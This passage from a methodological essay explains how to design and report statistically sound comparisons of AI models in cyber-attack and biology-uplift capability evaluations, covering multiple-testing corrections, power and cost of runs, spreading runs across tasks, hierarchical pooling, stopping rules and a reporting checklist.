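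The result also depends on which tests the analyst corrects together. Erdem applied Holm's correction to all 37 comparisons, and the adjusted p-value for Qwen against Claude rose to 0.052, which is no longer significant. Correcting for only six tests is reasonable if the reader just wants to know which models are better at listing files, but a reader who looks through all the results for any difference needs the correction for all 37. The analyst should choose the set of tests before seeing the p-values. Erdem states that the choice of the 37 did not depend on their results. However, the full analysis covered 11 measures for each pair, or 66 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would have been at least as strict.

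The choice of comparisons can matter even more in small trials. In the joint test of Kimi K3 and two stronger models, the lowest p-value among the three pairs is 0.02, for Kimi K3's one success in ten against another model's seven. This is above Holm's first threshold of 0.0167, so no difference is significant. But if the only question is how Kimi K3 compares with each of the other two, there are two tests and the first threshold is 0.025, so that difference is significant.

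Adjusting for multiple tests does not correct for the service errors. Qwen's lead over Claude on listing files has an adjusted p-value of 0.018 or 0.052, depending on the family of tests, but it exists only because the errors stopped so many of Claude's runs. Claude listed the files in all 58 of its runs without errors, while Qwen listed them in 79 of 100. Excluding the runs with errors puts Claude ahead, with a p-value below 0.001.

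### What one server leaves open

Erdem's models all faced the same three weaknesses in every run, so the intervals describe their success rates on that one target, as with AISI's simulated networks.

Suppose a model's success rate averages 50% over many servers, with a standard deviation of 20 points between servers. If an evaluator picks one server at random and makes 100 runs on it, the result estimates the average with a standard error of 20.5 points. Splitting the 100 runs evenly across ten randomly chosen servers would cut the standard error to 7.8 points. The 20-point standard deviation is an assumption, and checking it requires runs on more than one server.

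Irregular's results for newer models show how much the choice of targets can matter. On FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 49 percentage points on Easy challenges, 15 on Medium ones and 22 on Hard ones. Neither solved an Elite challenge. Testing only on Medium challenges would have shown a modest improvement, and testing only on Elite challenges would have shown none, even after thousands of runs.

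The models' ranking could also change, as it did between services on Erdem's own server. Qwen usually started with the file server and Gemini with the shop. A server without open files would leave out the tasks Qwen did best, and one without a vulnerable shop would leave out one of Gemini's strengths. Erdem's standard instructions also named suitable tools and listed the stages of the attack in order, which may have helped some models more than others.

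Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target, and plans a follow-up with several targets, including some whose weaknesses change between runs. For judging these models in general, testing several targets matters more than the number of runs, because even the existing hundred runs per model cannot show whether Gemini would still lead on another server.

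## How to design a trial that can settle a comparison

Erdem's runs were all on one server, and no later analysis can make up for that. An evaluator has to choose the targets, the number of runs and the rules for counting them before the first run.

### The claim

A testable claim specifies the task or kind of task, the definition of success, the budget and whether the safeguards are on. "With safeguards off and 100 million tokens per run, model B completes this network in a larger share of runs than model A does" is testable, but "model B is more dangerous than model A" is too vague. One network is enough to test the first claim, but a claim about company networks in general has to be tested on many. If the claim is about an attacker who can keep retrying, the right measure is pass@k.

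Identifying the best model takes more evidence than establishing the models' general order. *FlavourBench* (2026) ranks models on 534 cooking tasks, then ranks them again on each of 5,000 subsets of about half the tasks. The typical subset gave almost the same order as the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean an identical order). But the model ranked first on the full set stayed first in only 46% of the subsets, so its first place is weak evidence that it is the strongest.

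### The smallest difference that matters

No trial can detect every difference, so the evaluator designs the trial around the smallest difference that would change a decision. If a developer would add the same safeguards to a model that succeeds 50% of the time as to one that succeeds 60% of the time, it would waste money to run a trial precise enough to distinguish the two.

The smallest difference that counts can determine whether a benchmark is large enough. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed published results with some tasks left out to see how many tasks were needed to compare models reliably. When any difference counted, 15% of the tasks were enough on AppWorld, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% were too few, because more than a quarter of the comparisons remained unresolved. SWE-bench Lite needed only 55% of its tasks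 when differences had to be at least five points to count, and 35% when they had to be at least ten. But a higher threshold doesn't always help. On tau-bench, the requirement rose from 25% of the tasks to 35% at ten points, probably because more pairs of models differ by about ten points than by about zero.

Percentage points can be a poor guide when success is rare. A model with success rate p needs 1/p runs on average to succeed once. Raising the rate from 50% to 60% reduces the average from 2 runs to 1.7, while raising it from 1% to 5% reduces it from 100 runs to 20. An attacker who pays for every run would care much more about the second change, although it is only four points.

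### The number of runs

Power is the probability that a trial detects a difference of a given size if it exists. The usual target is 80%, with a two-sided false-alarm rate of 5%. For two models with separate runs and true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs each model needs is

n = [ 1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The first term in the brackets, divided by √n, is the observed gap needed for significance. The second, also divided by √n, is the margin by which the true gap must exceed that threshold for 80% of trials to reach it.

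For rates of 30% and 50%, the two terms are 1.358 and 0.571. They add up to 1.929, and squaring that gives 3.72. Dividing by 0.2² gives 93 runs per model. With 93 runs each, an observed gap of about 14 percentage points or more is significant.

| True success rates | Runs per model | Runs per model with Fisher's test | Cost per model at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% and 56% | 17 | about 21 | $2,900 |
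| 30% and 50% | 93 | about 103 | $15,600 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 | about 408 | $65,200 |

Fisher's exact test needs a few more runs because it is conservative. The costs are for the standard formula.

The first row uses the rates observed in the invented example, where model A succeeded in one of nine runs and model B in five of nine. Even if those were the true rates, Fisher's test with nine runs per model would detect the difference only 38% of the time. Planning a new trial around them is also risky, because a gap that attracts attention in a small pilot is often partly luck. If the true rates were 20% and 50%, the new trial would need 39 runs per model instead of 17.

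These evaluations often produce clustered results or compare more than two models, and both increase the number of runs needed. For clustered results, the evaluator multiplies the required number of independent runs by the design effect. With 12 drone launches per trial and a correlation of 0.2 between launches in the same trial, 93 independent runs become about 300 launches, or 25 trials. Comparing more models requires a stricter threshold for each pair. For rates of 30% and 50%, the Bonferroni correction raises 93 runs to 125 for three models and 159 for five.

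Comparing low success rates takes many runs. Distinguishing 1% from 5%, for example, takes about 285 per model. If the question is only whether one model's success rate is below some limit, the evaluator can choose enough runs to show this if they all fail. With no successes, 59 runs put the 95% upper bound below 5%, and 299 put it below 1%. But a model whose true rate is a tenth of the limit will still succeed at least once about a quarter of the time, which leaves the upper bound above the limit. A plan that tolerates one success needs 93 runs for the 5% limit.

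### What 93 runs would cost

The $168 in the table is the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. The Astra models succeeded in every completed run there, so comparing success rates of 30% and 50% would require a harder network, but the figure gives a rough idea of what a trial would cost. Running GPT-6 Astra as the second model, at its median of $429, would add about $39,900, for a total of about $55,500.

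The actual total could be quite different because it depends on the mean cost per run, and a few very long runs can push the mean well above the median. Constantin puts the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run at about $50, so costs do vary. Failed runs may also cost more than successful ones if the model keeps working until its budget runs out.

Smaller tasks are much cheaper. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI's narrow tasks cost about $15 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those figures count only tasks that both models in a comparison solved reliably. At those prices, 93 runs would cost about $1,400 with Claude and $26 with DeepSeek.

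### A trial of 153 people with nine successes

A large sample can still produce little information if success is rare. A clear example is the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which tested people instead of models. For eight weeks, 153 novices did laboratory tasks that model how a virus is made from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

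Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The Newcombe interval for the difference runs from ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better. That excludes the gain of about 22 points that the investigators had planned for, so the trial is good evidence against a very large effect. But the interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

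The investigators expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power. Experts and experienced forecasters also guessed too high, at 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

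Doubling the odds of success raises a 6.6% success rate to 12.3%, and a trial would need about 400 people per group to detect that with 80% power. The same doubling raises a 50% rate to 67%, which would take about 140 people per group to detect with the same power. Measuring an intermediate outcome that about half the participants reach can therefore be more informative than measuring a final outcome that hardly anyone reaches.

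The trial's intermediate outcomes did suggest some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (one-sided p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). This second result is less trustworthy than its p-value suggests, because AI help might affect who keeps attending, which would leave groups that are no longer random. The AI group also had higher completion at 21 of 22 steps, but this is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would provide, because the same people attempted all the steps and anyone stuck at an early one could not reach the later ones. In a statistical model of how far each person progressed, the probability that AI helped was 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

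The investigators had also registered one milestone for each task in advance, but most of these came too late in the work to separate people who made good early progress from those who made almost none. An evaluator planning a test of exploits or robot scripts could use a small pilot to find a milestone that about half the runs reach. However, reaching a milestone is a less direct measure of danger than finishing the task.

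### Dividing the runs between tasks

Suppose an evaluator can afford 200 runs per model and wants the average success rate over a wide population of tasks. The variance formula for benchmarks gives the standard error for each way of dividing them. If the tasks' success rates average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.35, the task variance is 0.35² = 0.1225 and the run variance is 0.25 − 0.1225 = 0.1275. With 20 tasks and ten runs each, the standard error is

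√(0.1225/20 + 0.1275/200) = 0.082.

With 100 tasks and two runs each, it is 0.043.

| Tasks × runs per task | Standard error of one model's average | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 20 | 0.11 | 33 points |
| 20 × 10 | 0.08 | 24 points |
| 50 × 4 | 0.06 | 17 points |
| 100 × 2 | 0.04 | 14 points |
| 200 × 1 | 0.04 | 12 points |

The last column assumes that both models attempt the same tasks and that their success rates across tasks have a correlation of 0.5. It comes from Miller's formula for the smallest detectable difference,

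δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K)/T),

where T is the number of tasks, K is the number of runs per task, σ²_A and σ²_B are the two models' run variances, and ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between their success rates. The factor 2.8 is 1.96 + 0.84. The first two rows are somewhat optimistic, because the normal approximation is poor with so few tasks.

If every run costs the same and tasks are free, one run per task is always best. In practice somebody has to build the tasks, and Zero Energy took five months. If building a task costs B and a run costs R, the best number of runs per task is

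K = √( (run variance/task variance) × (B/R) ).

With the variances above, K is about 5 if a task costs 25 times as much as a run, and about 10 if it costs 100 times as much. A second run of each task also lets the evaluator estimate the two variances separately, which helps in planning the next trial.

When the number of tasks is fixed, repeated runs can still help a good deal. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Using the same total of 1,980 runs on 1,980 different questions, one run each, would reduce it to about 4 points.

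An evaluator can run some tasks more times than others. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed budget between covering more tasks and repeating some of them. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the method gave narrower intervals on average than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations. With the same 1,100 outputs, the median reduction in width was 30.6%. Because an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, uniform sampling would need about twice as many outputs to match that.

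A single fixed target is the right choice when the decision concerns that target. A company testing its own network needs the success rate on that network, not an average across companies, and a laboratory that owns one type of robot needs the success rate on that type. One target is also enough to show that a model can succeed at all, or to check whether a new safeguard lowers a model's success rate when nothing else changes.

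### Pooling information across tasks

Two runs per task give a fairly good estimate of the average success rate but a very poor estimate of each task's own rate. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates both at once. It treats the tasks' rates as draws from a common distribution and pulls each task's estimate towards the average, more strongly when the task has few runs. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

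In a simple version, the rates follow a beta distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. A task with c successes in K runs then gets the estimate

(c + m × w)/(K + w), where w = m(1 − m)/s² − 1.

The average counts as w extra runs. Suppose a model succeeds in both of its runs on a task, and the average over all tasks is 50%. If s is 0.35, as before, w is about 1 and the estimate for that task is 83%. If the tasks are much more alike and s is 0.1, w is 24 and the estimate is only 54%.

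*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's software for such models and recommends it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The models can represent runs within tasks, tasks within domains and several AI models at once, and can handle unequal numbers of runs. A t-test on averages discards most of that structure. However, the analyst has to specify prior distributions and check that the calculation has worked. A handful of tasks provides little information about s, so the prior largely determines how strong the pull is.

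Partial pooling can also hide the result that matters most for safety. Suppose a model's success rates across tasks average 5% with a standard deviation of 5 points, but it succeeds in both runs on one especially dangerous task. The pooled estimate for that task is 14.5%, which is reasonable if the task resembles the others but far too low if the model is unusually good at it. An evaluator who uses a hierarchical model should therefore also publish the raw counts and rerun any task with a surprising result.

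The novice trial shows how much an estimate can depend on modelling assumptions. The raw ratio of success rates on the core tasks was 0.79, slightly favouring the internet group. A hierarchical model that pooled all five laboratory tasks gave 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35, slightly favouring the AI group. The pooled estimate is better only if AI help has broadly similar effects on different tasks. The investigators describe the model as a post-hoc analysis, fitted after the main result came out. Their other models gave similar pooled estimates but different ones for individual tasks.

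Evaluators who prefer to avoid priors can cite Arawjo, who kept the evalstats software frequentist but conceded that one of its recommended intervals is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods.

### Equal conditions

A difference between two models means little if one had better tools or more time. *SQBench* (2026) is a good example of equal conditions. It gave 27 model configurations the same 220 tasks, with the same starting files, tool permissions, time limits and scoring rules, and it treated different reasoning settings of one model as separate configurations. Each configuration had one run per task, and the evaluators did not pick the best of several attempts or repair any output. They also did not freeze the web pages that models could visit during the test, so some inequality remained.

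Equal budgets can mean equal tokens or equal money. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run, one run on The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 costs as much as 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model with a 5% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 71 independent runs. Equal tokens are better suited to comparing the models' skill, and equal money to estimating what an attacker could do with a given budget.

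Equal prompting is harder to define. Instructions that the evaluators developed with one model may put another at a disadvantage. AISI acknowledges that it may slightly underestimate open-weight models because it did not tune them for its tests. A fairer rule is to spend the same number of hours or trial runs adapting the prompt and tools to each model, using practice tasks that don't count towards the score. The evaluators then leave the set-up unchanged. Alternating the models' runs over the same days prevents a slow server or a network fault from affecting only one of them.

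### Rules fixed in advance

Before seeing any results, the evaluator should write down the main comparison, the definition of success, the statistical test and how to treat refusals and interrupted runs. Publishing the plan, or registering it with an outside body, lets readers check that the evaluator followed it. The novice trial's investigators registered their protocol before the work began and their statistical plan before they learned who was in which group. The scientists who assessed the samples also did not know who was in which group.

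Investigators sometimes have to change their plans during or after a trial. On the second day of this trial, so few people passed the pipetting test that the investigators let those who met an easier standard move on. They applied this change to both groups and reported it. They also changed the success threshold for making the virus after the study had ended, but before they knew which results came from the AI group. Such changes are much less worrying than changing a threshold once the evaluator knows which side would benefit.

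### When to stop

Stopping at the first success is a natural way to save money, but it exaggerates the success rate. If the first success comes on run N, the observed rate is 1/N, and its average over many such trials is

−p × ln(p)/(1 − p).

If testing stops at a model's first success, on run N, then 1/N overestimates the success rate on average. The average estimate is 52% for a model with a true rate of 30%, and 26% for a true rate of 10%, mainly because some models succeed on the first run by luck and score 100%. An evaluator who only wants to show that a model can succeed can still stop at the first success, provided nobody then reports 1/N as the success rate. If the evaluator plans to stop at the r-th success, where r is at least 2 and N is the run on which that success occurs, (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate. For example, a third success on run ten gives 2/9, or 22%, instead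 of 30%.

Checking the p-value repeatedly causes a similar problem in comparisons. If two models are equally good, and the evaluator tests for a difference after every 20% of the planned runs and stops as soon as p is below 0.05, the false-alarm rate is about 14% instead of 5%.

A planned sequential design uses stricter thresholds to allow for the extra looks. With one look halfway and one at the end, a threshold of 0.029 at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. For rates of 30% and 50%, the maximum rises from 93 runs per model to about 104, but the trial will stop halfway about 46% of the time, so it will use about 80 runs per model on average. If there is no real difference, it will usually run to the end and use more runs than the fixed design. A trial that stops early also tends to overestimate the difference, but standard methods can correct the estimate and its interval because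 the stopping rule is known.

A trial can also stop when its estimate is precise enough. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding runs until the credible intervals narrow to a width chosen in advance. This rule doesn't directly favor either model, because the evaluator isn't waiting for a particular winner. The paper also recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals do not overlap, which is stricter than necessary.

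The posterior after a given set of results is the same whatever made the evaluator stop, so some Bayesians see less need for special rules. This doesn't remove the exaggeration for a model whose true rate is 30%, because the posterior is well calibrated only on average over models whose rates follow the prior. An evaluator who relies on the Bayesian argument therefore needs a prior that others would accept.

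Sequential designs save the most in large test campaigns. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives the example of 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each and five repetitions, which takes a million calls per model.

### The costs of being wrong

Under the usual convention of 5% false alarms and 80% power, a trial has a 20% chance of missing a real difference, four times the false alarm rate. That makes sense for a scientific journal that wants to avoid publishing false findings, but less for a developer deciding whether a new model needs stronger safeguards, because missing a dangerous improvement could be much worse than adding an unnecessary filter.

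Putting detection of real differences ahead of avoiding false alarms requires only a few more runs. For rates of 30% and 50%, a trial with a false-alarm rate of 20% and power of 95% needs 101 runs per model, compared with 93 for the conventional design. False alarms also do harm, because they can lead to extra filters that block legitimate security and biology work, so the right balance depends on the decision.

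A developer may instead want to show that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one. To do this, the developer has to choose a margin, the largest increase in success rate it would accept, and show that the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below it. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a trial with few runs will rarely find a significant difference even if one exists. If both models have a true success rate of 30% and the margin is ten points, the trial needs about 330 runs per model for 80% power.

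Luettgau and colleagues recommend basing the decision to act on probabilities rather than a fixed threshold. They ask why a developer who becomes concerned at a success rate of 25% should treat a score of 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky. Suppose a model succeeds in two of ten runs. The observed rate of 20% is below the threshold, but with a uniform prior there is a 46% probability that the true rate is above 25%. If failing to act on a dangerous model is ten times as bad as acting needlessly, the developer should act whenever that probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. The developer should therefore act after even one success in ten, which gives a probability of 20%, but not after none, which gives 4%.

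### When only ten runs are affordable

Ten runs per model can detect only very large differences. At that sample size, Fisher's test has 84% power if the true rates are 10% and 80%, 67% if they are 10% and 70%, and about 5% if they are 30% and 50%. An evaluator who expects a moderate difference should not present ten runs per model as a comparison.

The runs are still worth making because they can show that a model is capable of a task and give a rough range for its success rate. If the claim is about many kinds of target and the tasks already exist, one run on each of ten tasks is better than ten runs on one. With the variances used above, spreading the runs this way reduces the standard error from 37 points to 16. Counting completed steps or milestones adds information from failed runs.

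The report should give the counts, the intervals and the limits of the trial, and leave out the ranking. For AISI's two versions of Mythos Preview, it could read: "The newer version completed the network in six of ten runs (95% Wilson interval 31% to 83%) and the earlier one in three of ten (11% to 60%). The difference was 30 percentage points (95% Newcombe interval −12 to 60). Ten runs of each version are too few to establish which succeeds more often." Publishing the result of every run lets another institute add ten more runs under the same conditions.

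*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* argues that the tools for this kind of reporting already exist but evaluators have adopted them unevenly. Arawjo suggests that even people given well-calibrated statistics might ignore the uncertainty when making decisions, but has not yet tested this with users.

### Reporting checklist

- State the claim, the smallest difference that matters and the power to detect it.
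- Give the exact model versions, dates, prompts, tools, token and time limits, and whether safeguards were on.
- Define success, and state who or what judged it.
- Give the number of tasks, how the evaluators chose them and the number of runs on each.
- Account for every run that started: successes, failures, refusals and interruptions. Give the success rate with and without the excluded runs.
- Give an interval for each model's rate and for the difference, and name the methods.
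- Identify any clusters and explain how the analysis allows for them.
- List all the comparisons made, the correction for multiple tests and the stopping rule.
- Record every change to the plan, with its date and whether the evaluators had seen the results.
- Publish the outcome of each run, or the counts per task if the details are sensitive.
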